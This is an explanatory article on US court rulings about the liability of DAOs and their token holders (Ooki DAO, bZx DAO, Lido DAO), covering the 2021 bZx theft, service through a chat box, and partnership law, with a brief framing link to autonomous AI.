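# The DAO liability rulings (CFTC v. Ooki DAO and Sarcuni v. bZx DAO) and responsibility for autonomous AI

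## What happened at bZx, and how does the law treat a group that forms no company?

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* and *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* are federal lawsuits in California over the same cryptocurrency trading service. The founders ran the service through a company until August 2021, then handed it to the holders of a digital token, who governed it by vote and never registered a company of their own. In the first suit, a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), accused the group of running an illegal trading platform. In the second, customers who had lost money in a theft sued the group and people and firms they believed were its members. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), and its counterpart for the state's Southern District, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), each remarked that the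 case appeared to be the first of its kind. Both courts had to consider who is legally responsible for a business that runs on software and votes, without a company. AI systems that trade or make payments without a person approving each step raise a similar question.

### The service and its software

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX LLC, a Delaware company, and used it to run bZx, a service for lending and margin trading (betting on prices with borrowed money), from about June 2019. The CFTC's settlement order of September 2022, *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, is the most detailed public account of how bZx worked. The founders settled without admitting or denying the findings, so what follows is largely the regulator's version.

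The service consisted of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that run when set conditions are met. They are not necessarily contracts in the legal sense. A trader who expected the currency ether to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, deposited collateral with one of these programs. The program borrowed DAI from a pool funded by other users, swapped it for ether on a separate exchange, locked the ether away and sent the trader a token representing the position, which could pay five times the price movement. If the position lost too much, the software could sell the collateral, and no employee had to approve the sale or any earlier step.

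bZeroX was still in charge of the service. It held the administrator keys, credentials that let it pause trading, block withdrawals, rewrite the smart contracts and move the funds inside them. The CFTC found that the company had used the keys several times to freeze the service after reported thefts. bZeroX also charged about $500,000 in fees between June 2020 and August 2021.

Users who supplied money to the lending pool received interest and a second token, BZRX, which was a governance token, meaning that it carried votes on how the service ran. Each holder's share of the votes equaled their share of the BZRX. Bean and Kistner also had allocations of BZRX.

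### The handover

Around 23 August 2021, bZeroX transferred the service and its keys to the bZx DAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that governs software or funds by token votes recorded on a blockchain. At bZx, a proposal began as a discussion on an online forum. If enough people liked it, it went to a non-binding poll and then to a binding vote on the blockchain. Individuals the DAO had authorised then carried it out.

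The DAO was autonomous only in a loose sense. The day after the handover, the founders asked token holders to fund the staff. The forum post, *DAO Omnibus Funding*, put the treasury at more than 400 million BZRX, then worth about $170 million, and proposed pay for named workers, including $86,000 a year plus tokens for an operations lead. The holders approved the plan in September. In the CFTC's view, the DAO ran the service just as the company had.

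On a public call, Kistner explained the handover by saying that other firms were getting legal notices. He said bZx wanted to be sure that when regulators asked it to comply there would be "nothing we can really do", because the founders would have given everything to the community. The CFTC concluded that Bean and Kistner had chosen a DAO to put the service beyond oversight. Kistner's remark may have been literally accurate about the founders, who could no longer change the software on their own authority, but it was wrong about the group, whose members could still vote to use the keys.

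In December 2021 the DAO took the name Ooki DAO, and BZRX holders could exchange their tokens for OOKI. The Northern District court treated this as a renaming, while the Southern District court called Ooki DAO the direct successor of bZx DAO. The governance worked the same way before and after.

### The theft of November 2021

By then the service ran on the Ethereum, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain blockchains. On or about 5 November 2021 a bZx developer received an email with a Word document attached. According to bZx's account, quoted by The Record in *Hacker steals $55 million from bZx DeFi platform*, the document contained a malicious macro that ran on the developer's personal computer and exposed the recovery phrase of his private wallet. The thief emptied that wallet and also found the far more valuable private keys to the service on Polygon and Binance Smart Chain.

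The thief used those keys to drain the funds on both blockchains, then altered the smart contracts to take more. Many users had given the contracts unlimited permission to move certain tokens out of their wallets, and the altered contracts used that permission, as PortSwigger reported in *bZx crypto heist results in reported losses of more than $55m*. Total losses came to about $55 million. bZx had advertised itself as "non-custodial", meaning that customers kept control of their own assets, but this gave them little protection once someone else could rewrite the code.

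The attack did not reach the Ethereum contracts, whose key the developer had already moved, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022). On the other two blockchains, if the plaintiffs are right, one person's computer still held keys that could be used to take all the funds, more than two months after the founders had announced that token holders were in control. The CFTC, however, found that the DAO held all the keys the company once had. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless token holders could control the protocol by vote without possessing the keys.

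The plaintiffs alleged that bZx had already been hacked three times in 2020, with initial losses of about $9 million, and that at least one of those hacks involved phishing.

The DAO's treasury could not cover the loss. A forum post, *Consolidated Compensation Proposal for Victims of 5 Nov 2021 BZX Attack*, listed the treasury's holdings as about 43.4 million BZRX, worth some $15.2 million, plus a much larger stock that would become available gradually until July 2024. Token holders approved *Compensation Plan*, which a member posted under the wallet address 0x3e7f…9a36 and which would repay lost BZRX in BZRX. Victims who lost other currencies got "debt tokens", which the DAO would buy back each month with 30% of the service's revenue, as Blockworks reported in *Hacked DAO Faces Lawsuit as Users Try To Recoup Stolen Funds*.

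The plaintiffs say that repaying in full at that rate would take thousands of years. Before the handover, 30% of the fee income the CFTC recorded would have been about $130,000 a year, enough to clear a debt of, say, $40 million in around three centuries. For the plaintiffs' figure to be right, income must have fallen a long way since then. That is plausible after a theft of this size, but no court has tested their claim.

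### Companies, partnerships and associations

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, owe debts and be sued in its own name. When an LLC cannot pay its debts, its creditors take the company's assets, and the owners lose what they invested but normally keep their houses and savings. Owners are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves, and courts sometimes hold them liable for the debts of a company they have abused. Some statutes also extend liability to the people in charge, which is how the CFTC held Bean and Kistner liable for what bZeroX had done. Limited liability comes with registration, so bZeroX had it, but the DAO did not because nobody had registered it as a legal entity.

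Under California's default rule, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied this statute. Two friends who buy a van, sell coffee from it and share the decisions and the takings are partners, even if they have never discussed the matter. They must have intended to do business together, but they can take on a partner's liabilities without intending to.

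An unincorporated association is a broader category. It is a group of people who have joined by mutual consent for a common purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. Courts have treated a darts league and a protest coalition as unincorporated associations. The label mainly determines whether a claimant can sue the group in its own name, and does not by itself make any member pay. Under the California Corporations Code's *Liability And Enforcement Of Judgments* (2007), a money judgment against an association can be collected only from the association's property, so a claimant who wants a member's savings also needs a judgment against that member.

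Whether a claimant can hold members liable depends heavily on whether the association is for profit. In a nonprofit association, membership alone does not make someone liable, as the California Law Revision Commission (2005) noted. In a for-profit association, the CFTC argued, members are liable for the group's debts as partners would be. So the same DAO may be sued as an association while its members are held liable as partners.

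### What a small token holder could owe

Partners are jointly and severally liable, meaning a claimant may recover the whole debt from any one of them. *Section 16306* of the California Corporations Code (2024) applies this rule to all of a partnership's obligations, with limited exceptions.

The nineteen named plaintiffs in *Sarcuni* lost $1.7 million between them. If they proved that the DAO was a partnership, that it was negligent and that a person who held 0.1% of all BZRX on the day of the theft was a partner, that person would be liable to them for the full $1.7 million, not just a proportional share of $1,700. They had proved none of this by the time of the 2023 ruling.

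The plaintiffs could not collect at once. Under the California Corporations Code's *Section 16307* (2023), a judgment against a partnership is not a judgment against a partner, so they must sue the holder personally and win. Even then they must normally exhaust the partnership's assets before touching the holder's. The rule has five exceptions:

- the plaintiffs have already tried to collect from the partnership and come up short;
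- the partnership is in bankruptcy;
- the partner has waived the protection;
- the partner is liable on some independent ground;
- a court gives permission, because the partnership's assets are clearly insufficient, because pursuing them would be excessively burdensome, or because fairness calls for it.

The assets-first rule would in theory have protected this holder, since the $15.2 million treasury was about nine times the claim. But a court officer cannot seize tokens without the keys, and a treasury made of the DAO's own token loses value as a creditor sells it. A comment that the Maine Legislature printed with its version of the same uniform act says a court might let a creditor skip this step when, for example, the partners have assets in the state and the partnership has none. A DAO with no address anywhere is close to that situation.

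If the treasury yields nothing and the holder pays everything, the holder has a right of contribution. Under California Corporations Code section 16807, a partner who has paid more than their share can recover the excess from the other partners when the partnership winds up. By default, partners split profits equally and share losses in the same proportion. Another comment in the Maine text contrasts this with corporate shareholders, whose profits follow their investment. Partners can agree to a different split. In *Wall v. Siegel*, Presiding Justice Vogel (1998) reversed a trial judge who had divided a debt equally among three partners. Their agreement gave one of them half of the general partners' profits, so he had to bear half the debt.

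If the debt is divided by token holdings, the holder's share is $1,700, and the holder can claim the other $1,698,300 from the other partners. If 5,000 holders split it equally, the holder's share is $340. Either way, most of the money has to come from people known only by their wallet addresses, and the partners who can be found must cover what the others fail to pay. If the holders who can be found own 2% of the tokens, including this holder's 0.1%, this holder bears a twentieth of the debt, or $85,000.

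Liability also depends on when a holder bought the token, which changes hands every day. A new partner is not personally liable for obligations the partnership incurred before they joined, so someone who first bought BZRX a week after the theft should risk no more than the value of their tokens on this claim.

### How much the two rulings prove

Neither case reached a trial. Ooki DAO never appeared to defend itself, and the CFTC won a default judgment. To enter one, a judge accepts the well-pleaded facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they justify the judgment. Nobody cross-examines the plaintiff's witnesses or argues the defendant's side of the law. A default judgment binds the defendant like any other, but it is weak evidence of how a court would rule if the defendant contested the case.

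The *Sarcuni* ruling was on a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. At this stage too, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour. A claim survives if it is plausible, meaning more than merely possible but not necessarily probable. Two of the defendants, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, told the court that they had never held BZRX tokens. If true, that would probably have ended the case against them. Judge Larry Burns kept them in because they had offered no evidence and the complaint supported the inference that they had held tokens. He left the question for the parties to investigate. The law firm Dechert noted in *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* (2023) that the court had found the partnership theory plausible but had not said that DAOs are always partnerships.

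The two suits overlapped. Judge Burns drew on the CFTC's settlement with the founders, which included a $250,000 penalty. The CFTC (2022) announced that settlement on the day it sued Ooki DAO.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2022 | Customers file *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* in the Southern District of California. |
| 22 September 2022 | The CFTC settles with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner, and sues Ooki DAO in the Northern District. |
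| 20 December 2022 | Judge William Orrick rules that the CFTC has validly served Ooki DAO and may sue it as an unincorporated association. |
| 27 March 2023 | Judge Burns lets the negligence claim go forward on the partnership theory against some defendants and dismisses it against others, with leave to amend. |
| June 2023 | Judge Orrick enters a default judgment against Ooki DAO. |

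## On what grounds did a court hold Ooki DAO liable?

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner for $250,000 over charges of running an unregistered trading service. The same day, it sued Ooki DAO, the only defendant, on the same charges in the Northern District of California.

### Membership by voting

The CFTC's settlement order, *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, gave two grounds for holding Bean and Kistner liable. First, they had controlled bZeroX until August 2021, and the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, can make people who control a company liable for its violations. Second, they were members of the DAO after the handover because they had voted their tokens. The CFTC reasoned that a holder who votes has chosen to help govern the trading software, and so is liable for the DAO's debts as a partner would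 be. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) also defined the DAO as the holders who had voted, and asked for an injunction covering all of them.

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger voted against both actions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022), she objected to holding people liable because they were members of an association, though not to the charges against bZeroX or to holding its founders liable as the people in control. The Act makes one person responsible for another's violation only if the violator was that person's agent, or if the person aided and abetted the violation or controlled the violator. To support liability through membership, the CFTC had cited two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall case. All three were private suits under state law, which Mersinger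 thought a poor basis for penalties that only a government can impose.

She also thought that voting was an arbitrary place to draw the line. If two people held tokens over the same period and only one voted, on a matter unrelated to trading law, only the voter would be liable for all the DAO's violations. Even a vote in favour of obeying the law would make the voter a member, so a cautious holder would never vote. Mersinger wanted the CFTC to write a rule after public comment, and complained that it had never before stated its view that voting made token holders liable. Haun Ventures, an investment firm, petitioned for a rule that would let holders vote without becoming liable for everything the DAO did later, according to LexBlog's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* (2022).

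In its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Amicus Curiae Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), the CFTC answered the worry about discouraging voters. It argued that nothing had stopped Ooki DAO from registering as a company that would shield its members, and that several states had created legal forms for this. This is a fair reply to the founders, but less so to a small token holder, who could not register the DAO alone. Registration would presumably have needed a vote, and on the CFTC's theory, anyone who voted for it would have become a member by doing so.

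Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires a violation by someone else, knowledge of the conduct and intentional help. She thought the evidence was compelling because they had set up the DAO to run the same service and kept marketing it. Her approach would have covered the founders but not a token holder whose only vote was on the change of name. It still needed a principal violator, which in this case was the DAO. Mersinger accepted that an unincorporated association could violate the Act, so her dissent undermined the theory of member liability much more than the idea of suing the DAO.

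### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

A federal court cannot proceed against a defendant until the plaintiff has served it by formally delivering the summons and complaint. Ooki DAO had no address and no officers. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted them in its discussion forum, and asked the court to accept that as service. On 28 September, a post on the DAO's Twitter account confirmed that the DAO had received the complaint and was discussing in its forum whether and how to respond. Judge William Orrick approved the method of service on 3 October.

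Four outside groups then asked to file briefs as amici curiae, non-parties whom a court allows to argue a point. They were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance; and Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, two firms that invested in cryptocurrency. Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his decision. He heard argument on 7 December and rejected the requests on 20 December in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

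The DeFi Education Fund (2022) objected to how the CFTC had served Ooki DAO and accused the agency of shifting its definition of the defendant. It argued that if the DAO consisted of the token holders who had voted, the CFTC had to choose a method of service likely to reach them, and the agency had offered no evidence that they read the forum or the chat box. If the DAO was instead the wider community that used the forum, the Fund said, the complaint had described the wrong defendant.

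Orrick answered that the CFTC was suing the organisation, so it was the organisation that needed notice. The amici conceded that the agency did not have to serve every holder. Since proposals usually began on the forum, at least some voters had to be reading it. After the CFTC posted the papers, people discussed the lawsuit on the forum, and the DAO held a non-binding poll on how to respond. Orrick also mentioned the national press coverage and the appearance of four amici. He thought that no single fact proved notice, but that together they were more than enough.

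Serving the papers through a chat box was more novel than the legal basis for allowing it. When an association has named no agent, California's usual method is to deliver the papers to a member and mail a copy to the association's last known address. That was impossible here, but California also lets a judge approve any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. Orrick also relied on a 2002 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above his own, which had allowed service by email on a company that listed no easily discoverable street address.

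At the December hearing the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Orrick ordered the agency to serve them as well, which he called a "belt-and-suspenders" measure. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals. They could hardly have organised a defence for the DAO, because they had agreed in their settlement not to vote, make proposals or otherwise take part in it, and they could not dispute the CFTC's findings in a case the CFTC had brought. Other holders were free to act, but coming forward would have identified them to an agency that believed voting members were liable for the DAO's debts.

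The amici warned that the CFTC had designed the lawsuit to end in a default judgment. Orrick was unconvinced, writing that the DAO knew about the case and that failing to appear would be a "strategic decision".

### Is a DAO a group of people or a piece of technology?

Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund argued that nobody could serve Ooki DAO because it was a technology, and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable.

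Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group for how they used their control over the trading software, not the software itself. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the administrator keys, and the token holders gained the same powers when the company handed the keys over. Orrick limited this answer to "this specific case". His argument depends on someone being able to change or stop the program, so it would be much harder to apply to smart contracts that nobody can alter.

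He then had to decide whether the group was an unincorporated association. California requires two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common, lawful purpose. Its courts also ask whether the group functions under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise it.

The judge easily found the first element met, because the DAO consisted of token holders and none of the amici disputed that token holders were persons. He therefore did not need to consider what would happen if a program held some of the tokens on its own account.

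The amici argued that there was little sign of mutual consent, because different people had cast different votes at different times. Orrick thought this confused joining a group with agreeing about what it should do, since a member who loses a vote is still a member. The founders had willingly transferred control, and a holder who did not want a say could sell the tokens or give them away.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed that Ooki DAO had the lawful purpose California law requires of an unincorporated association. California courts had held that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because their members do not join for a lawful purpose, and the CFTC was accusing Ooki DAO of running an illegal business. Orrick distinguished the DAO's purpose from its methods. It existed to govern a trading service, and running such a service is legal for anyone who follows the rules. He added that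 the amici had themselves praised the technology's social benefits. The objection would probably have made no difference, because the federal definition of an association does not require a lawful purpose and Orrick found that the DAO met that definition too.

Orrick went further than the CFTC's complaint when he discussed the DAO's purpose. He wrote that holders who never voted also seemed to be part of the DAO, since the point of holding a token was to be able to vote and nobody had suggested another reason. But some people buy tokens because they expect the price to rise, and bZx gave BZRX to users simply for lending money to its pool. Orrick's version removes the unfairness in Mersinger's example, but only by making the second holder a member as well. It also includes people who held a token for only part of the period in the complaint.

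However, the judge was deciding who made up the group, not who had to pay. Later in the same order, he wrote that it was "not clear" that the CFTC could make token holders pay individually if it sought money from the DAO's treasury.

The remaining requirements were the name, which nobody contested, and fairness. California sets a low bar for fairness, requiring only that people who dealt with the group contend that it violated their rights. The CFTC alleged that the service was operating in breach of federal law. Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible", and that it was fair for that to be the entity that governed the service. Without the low bar, this reasoning would be circular, because it would assume the violation that the CFTC still had to prove. Orrick repeated that he was deciding only whether the CFTC could sue the DAO, leaving the question of its liability under the Act for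 later.

### The default judgment

The DAO never responded, so the court clerk recorded its default. The CFTC then moved for default judgment, and the amici filed another brief opposing it. Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion on 8 June 2023 in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*.

The judge first confirmed that he had jurisdiction over a defendant with no fixed location. Because the Act allows the CFTC to serve defendants anywhere in the country, he needed to find only that the DAO had enough contact with the United States as a whole. The CFTC had alleged that holders voted from within the country. It also submitted declarations that Kistner had acted for the DAO there and that Bean had advertised the service on Twitter.

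Orrick then took up the question he had left open in December. The Act imposes liability on "any person" and defines the word to include associations, without defining "association". He held that the state and federal definitions he had already applied were good for this purpose as well as for service. If the facts in the complaint were true, Ooki DAO was an association, so it was a person under the Act and could be liable. He found three violations:

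- the DAO offered leveraged trades to ordinary customers outside a registered exchange;
- it acted as a futures commission merchant, a type of broker that takes orders and holds customers' money, without registering;
- it had no programme for checking its customers' identities, as the rules against money laundering require.

The court imposed three penalties of $214,514 each, or $643,542 in total. This was more than bZeroX had collected in fees in its last fourteen months or so. The total could have been far higher, because the CFTC's complaint described every unlawful trade as a separate violation, but the agency asked for only three penalties. The complaint also sought restitution for customers, but the court awarded none.

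The *Judgment* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently bars Ooki DAO from engaging in the conduct described in the complaint, trading commodity interests, or registering with the CFTC. The DAO must also take down its website. In case it does not, Judge Orrick extended the duty to any company in the United States that hosts the site or registers its domain name and has notice of the judgment. Such a company must remove the offending pages within its control, preserve the records and tell the CFTC about any other site the DAO runs.

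Taking down a website puts the service out of reach of most customers, but the smart contracts stay on the blockchain, where people with the right software can still use them directly. Orrick wrote that a takedown might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

In his judgment, the judge accepted as true that the service was still operating. The CFTC announced the next day that the court had ordered the DAO to pay. The judgment and the announcement came too early to show whether the DAO ever paid or whether the software stopped.

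### How much weight the ruling carries

In announcing the result, the CFTC described the ruling that a DAO is a person under the Act as "precedent-setting". The announcement included *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, in which McGinley (2023) called the result a "wake-up call" for anyone who hoped to avoid the law by adopting a DAO structure.

The ruling was new, and the CFTC can cite it in future cases. But a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district, though they may follow it if they find it persuasive. Only a higher court could have made it binding, and the amici had no right to appeal because they were not parties.

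Their briefs do make the ruling somewhat stronger than an ordinary default judgment. Experienced lawyers argued against the CFTC on whether a DAO is an association, in 2022 and again in 2023, and Orrick answered them in detail. No one tested the facts in the same way. The CFTC submitted a proposed order with a section headed "Findings of Fact", which Orrick declined to adopt.

The amici disputed one of those facts. They argued that token holders did not operate the trading service, since their votes did not open orders or enter positions. Orrick replied that he had already decided in December that holders controlled the keys and, through them, the software. But in December he had relied on the allegations in the complaint, and only to decide whether the CFTC could sue and serve the DAO. Most of his reasoning depended on this fact, yet nobody ever had to prove it. There was some reason to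 ask for proof, since the thief of November 2021 had found keys on one developer's computer.

Orrick gave two further reasons to think a dispute over the facts was unlikely, but neither adds much. He wrote that the founders had "admitted" running the platform unlawfully, but they had settled without admitting or denying anything. They did agree to let the CFTC treat its findings as true in its other cases, though the DAO was not a party to that agreement. He also pointed to similar facts in *Sarcuni*, which were only allegations.

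The court did not order any token holder to pay. The CFTC had asked for an injunction that named every holder who had voted, but the one Orrick issued names only the DAO. Under the federal rules, an injunction also binds people who know about it and act for the defendant or together with it, so a holder could be in contempt of court for keeping the service running, but not for merely owning a token.

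Bean and Kistner are the exception, but their liability comes from their settlement. They agreed to a penalty based partly on their votes, and the CFTC maintains that they are also liable for the DAO's debts. The agency told the court that it would have to bring a separate case to collect from any other holder.

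## When does holding a governance token make someone a partner?

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, nineteen customers sought a judgment against individual members of the DAO, which the CFTC had not done in its own lawsuit. Each had lost between $800 and $450,000 in the theft of November 2021. They sued Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, two of their companies, and two investment firms for negligence. The customers had to show that the DAO had been careless, and that these defendants were its partners and so owed its debts. Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 27 March 2023, taking the customers' allegations as true.

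### The DAO's duty to its users

California law generally holds people liable for harm they cause carelessly, but not for purely financial harm. If a builder's mistake closes a street, the shops on it usually can't recover their lost sales. The main exception is when the two sides have a "special relationship". Courts decide whether one exists by considering how far the transaction was meant to affect the claimant, how foreseeable and how certain the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

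Burns thought these factors favoured the customers because the service was meant for them, another attack was foreseeable after the three hacks of 2020, and bZx had allegedly told users they need never worry about hackers. He followed *Fabian v. LeMahieu*, a 2019 case in which another California judge found that the operators of a cryptocurrency exchange owed a duty to users whose coins were stolen.

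The founders replied that bZx, unlike that exchange, never had custody of its users' money. Burns found the distinction meaningless when a thief with one developer's keys could take everything. The founders also argued, correctly, that a hack does not prove negligence. But the customers had further alleged that bZx finished securing its Ethereum contracts and left the other two blockchains exposed. If so, bZx knew how to prevent the loss.

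Finally, the founders argued that the website's terms of use barred the claim. The link to those terms was in small type at the bottom of the home page, below at least eighteen other links, and nobody had to click "I agree". Burns held that the customers were not bound by terms they had no reason to know about.

If the DAO was a partnership, its negligence was enough to make every partner liable, so the judge in Sarcuni did not ask whether either investment firm had been careless.

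### Votes and profits as signs of ownership

The defendants did not appear to dispute that the token holders were an association, or that lending and margin trading was a business for profit. The parties argued over co-ownership, the remaining part of California's partnership test.

Courts give the most weight to a right to help manage the business. They also look for a share in its profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or work. Profit sharing is evidence of a partnership, but California does not require it.

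BZRX holders could propose and vote on hiring, spending and the DAO's goals. The founders said these votes covered only a narrow set of technical settings. Burns answered that a partner need not control the whole business, citing a 1953 decision that partners may leave management to one partner. That is sound law, but it fits small token holders awkwardly, because someone with 0.1% of the votes never had much power to give up.

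On profits, the customers alleged that holders could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays dividends. The founders objected that this was speculation about what holders might do and did not show that they had agreed to share anything. Burns thought the power to do so counted in favour of a partnership. He also relied on the CFTC's finding that people who supplied the lending pool received interest-bearing tokens as well as BZRX. This is weaker support, because the interest was payment for lending, and somebody who only bought BZRX on an exchange got none of it. On losses, Burns applied an old rule that people who agree to share profits have also agreed to share losses unless they say otherwise.

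Burns found evidence of contributions in the same lending pool, since some holders had received their BZRX for putting money into it. But the pool's lenders were also bZx customers, and customers were the victims of the theft. The defendants made a related argument against the proposed class action. The customers had said that none of them held "meaningful stakes" in BZRX. If that meant they held a little, the defendants argued, they were partners too and liable for their own losses. Burns replied that it could also mean they held none, and left the matter for the parties to investigate.

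The founders' broadest objection was that Burns would be making a "radical expansion" of partnership law. They argued that every BZRX holder would plausibly have management authority and unlimited personal liability, and would have to hand over evidence in lawsuits. Burns disagreed because "the partners" had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or anything similar. He quoted Kistner's remark about leaving regulators with nothing they could make the founders do. He also quoted a statement from a 1931 decision that courts do not tolerate partnerships designed to gain the advantages of business without its liabilities.

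Burns's evidence of that choice concerned the founders, Bean and Kistner. Someone who bought BZRX on an exchange a month after the handover had not chosen a legal structure, and Burns did not explain why the founders' motives should count against that person.

### Which defendants stayed in the case

Burns wrote that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner", so he only had to decide whether the allegations supported an inference that each defendant had held one.

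The customers alleged that Bean and Kistner took part in the DAO's decisions and that only token holders could do so. Burns inferred that both held tokens, though the customers had not directly alleged it. The founders argued that their LLCs protected them from liability. Burns answered that the customers were suing them as partners in the DAO, not as owners of the LLCs.

Burns dismissed the claim against Bean but allowed the customers to add facts. Even if Bean was a partner, the court needed a connection between him personally and California, and the customers alleged only that he knew Kistner had moved there and that he had discussed the business with Kistner. This requirement seriously limits partnership claims against a DAO in practice, because its members may live anywhere. The CFTC had an easier time in its case because the Commodity Exchange Act let it rely on contacts with the whole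 country.

Kistner remained a defendant, as did the two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. Hashed had said publicly that it invested in the BZRX token, but it told the court that the buyer was a South Korean individual, whom it did not name. AGE said it had signed an agreement for future tokens but did not say whether it received them.

Burns dismissed the claims against the two LLCs. bZeroX had dissolved before the theft, and nothing suggested that it had held BZRX. The customers alleged that Leveragebox was operating bZx's Fulcrum trading platform when the theft happened, but not that it held tokens, helped to govern the DAO or shared its profits. Because the theory based liability on partnership rather than each defendant's own conduct, the platform's alleged operator was dismissed while two investors who denied ever owning a token remained in the case.

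### Taking part at Lido

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) had to decide whether some of the best-known investors in cryptocurrency were partners in a much larger DAO. Lido pools customers' ether and "stakes" it, which means putting it up as collateral for the right to help confirm transactions on Ethereum. The DAO keeps 5% of the rewards, around $50 million a year based on the figures in the complaint. Holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on who confirms the transactions.

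Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued, claiming that LDO was a security that Lido had never registered. He conceded that four investment firms had not broken securities law directly, but argued that they were Lido's partners and therefore liable for its actions.

A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that Lido was only software. Chhabria pointed to Lido's votes, treasury and more than 70 employees, and found that Samuels had plausibly described a business run by people. He also found it plausible that the founders had formed a partnership, because they had set up a staking service together to make money.

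Samuels had a narrower idea of who belonged to it than the bZx customers did. In his view, the partners were those with "the capacity to meaningfully participate" in Lido's business, chiefly the large holders. The judge applied that theory to each firm:

- Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the original supply. Lido's website credited it with research and with writing code.
- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million, announced that it would be a "governance participant" and at least once given an opinion on what Lido should focus on.
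- Dragonfly, which the judge called a closer call, had bought $25 million of LDO. It then used its tokens to vote for a proposal to sell it more, and said it looked forward to being more active.
- Robot Ventures had joined other buyers in a purchase of 30 million LDO. Lido had praised its expertise and one of its founders had praised Lido, but Samuels did not allege that it had taken part in governance or said that it would.

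Robot Ventures was dismissed, though Samuels could ask to bring it back if evidence of a larger role emerged. The other three stayed in.

The defendants argued that Lido did not work like a partnership. By default, a new partner needs the consent of all the others, and a partnership must buy out a partner who leaves, whereas anyone can buy or sell LDO on an exchange. Chhabria replied that partners can change both rules by agreement, even an implied one. Because the founders had designed Lido to let people join by buying tokens, he thought it reasonable to infer that they had agreed to the change.

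They also argued that Samuels was a partner, and so equally to blame, because he had bought LDO. The same argument had caused trouble for the bZx customers. Under Burns's approach Samuels might well have been a partner, but the argument failed here because nothing suggested that he had helped to run Lido. The narrower theory also helps plaintiffs in securities cases. Courts usually do not treat a general partner's interest as a security, because partners can look after their own money. If only large, active holders are partners, a small buyer can more easily claim to have bought a security.

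| Test | Who counts as a member | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC's theory, September 2022 | Holders who voted | Personal liability for the DAO's debts |
| Ooki service order, December 2022 | Apparently all holders, including those who never voted | The group can be sued; members' own liability left open |
| *Sarcuni*, March 2023 | Anyone who held BZRX at the relevant time | Joint and several liability |
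| *Lido*, November 2024 | Holders able to take a meaningful part in the business | Joint and several liability |

The last row describes Samuels's theory, which Chhabria accepted only as plausible. He wrote that the evidence might show a smaller partnership, perhaps just the founders, or a larger one that included every holder. He noted that Samuels's theory differed from the one in *Sarcuni* but did not say which was right.

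The test is also hard to apply. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that he could not see how to separate the partners from everyone else with a vote. A fund might own 8% of the tokens and never vote, while an enthusiast with a few hundred tokens votes every week and writes half the proposals. The fund has more capacity to influence the business, but the enthusiast has done more to run it. The *Lido* ruling does not settle whether either is a partner.

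### Compound, and the cases since

Chhabria followed *Houghton v. Leshner* in leaving the boundary for later. Judge William Orrick, who had also decided the Ooki case, issued that ruling in 2023. Buyers of COMP, the governance token of the lending service Compound, had sued Compound's founder, its development company and several investors over unregistered securities. Orrick let the suit continue and left the exact extent of each defendant's liability to be decided at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence before trial, or at trial.

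*Houghton* depended less on partnership than the other two cases did. Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* reported that the court found it plausible that Compound Labs and its associates had themselves encouraged the public to buy COMP. A defendant that did so could be liable for its own conduct even if it was not a partner.

Defendants in both securities cases later tried to move the disputes to private arbitration, but the courts rejected both attempts in the autumn of 2025 without deciding who was a partner. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Justin Donoho, 2025) reports that the courts held that the defendants had lost any right to arbitrate by litigating for months before asking. In *Houghton*, the Ninth Circuit added that the defendants there could not rely on an arbitration agreement they had never signed.

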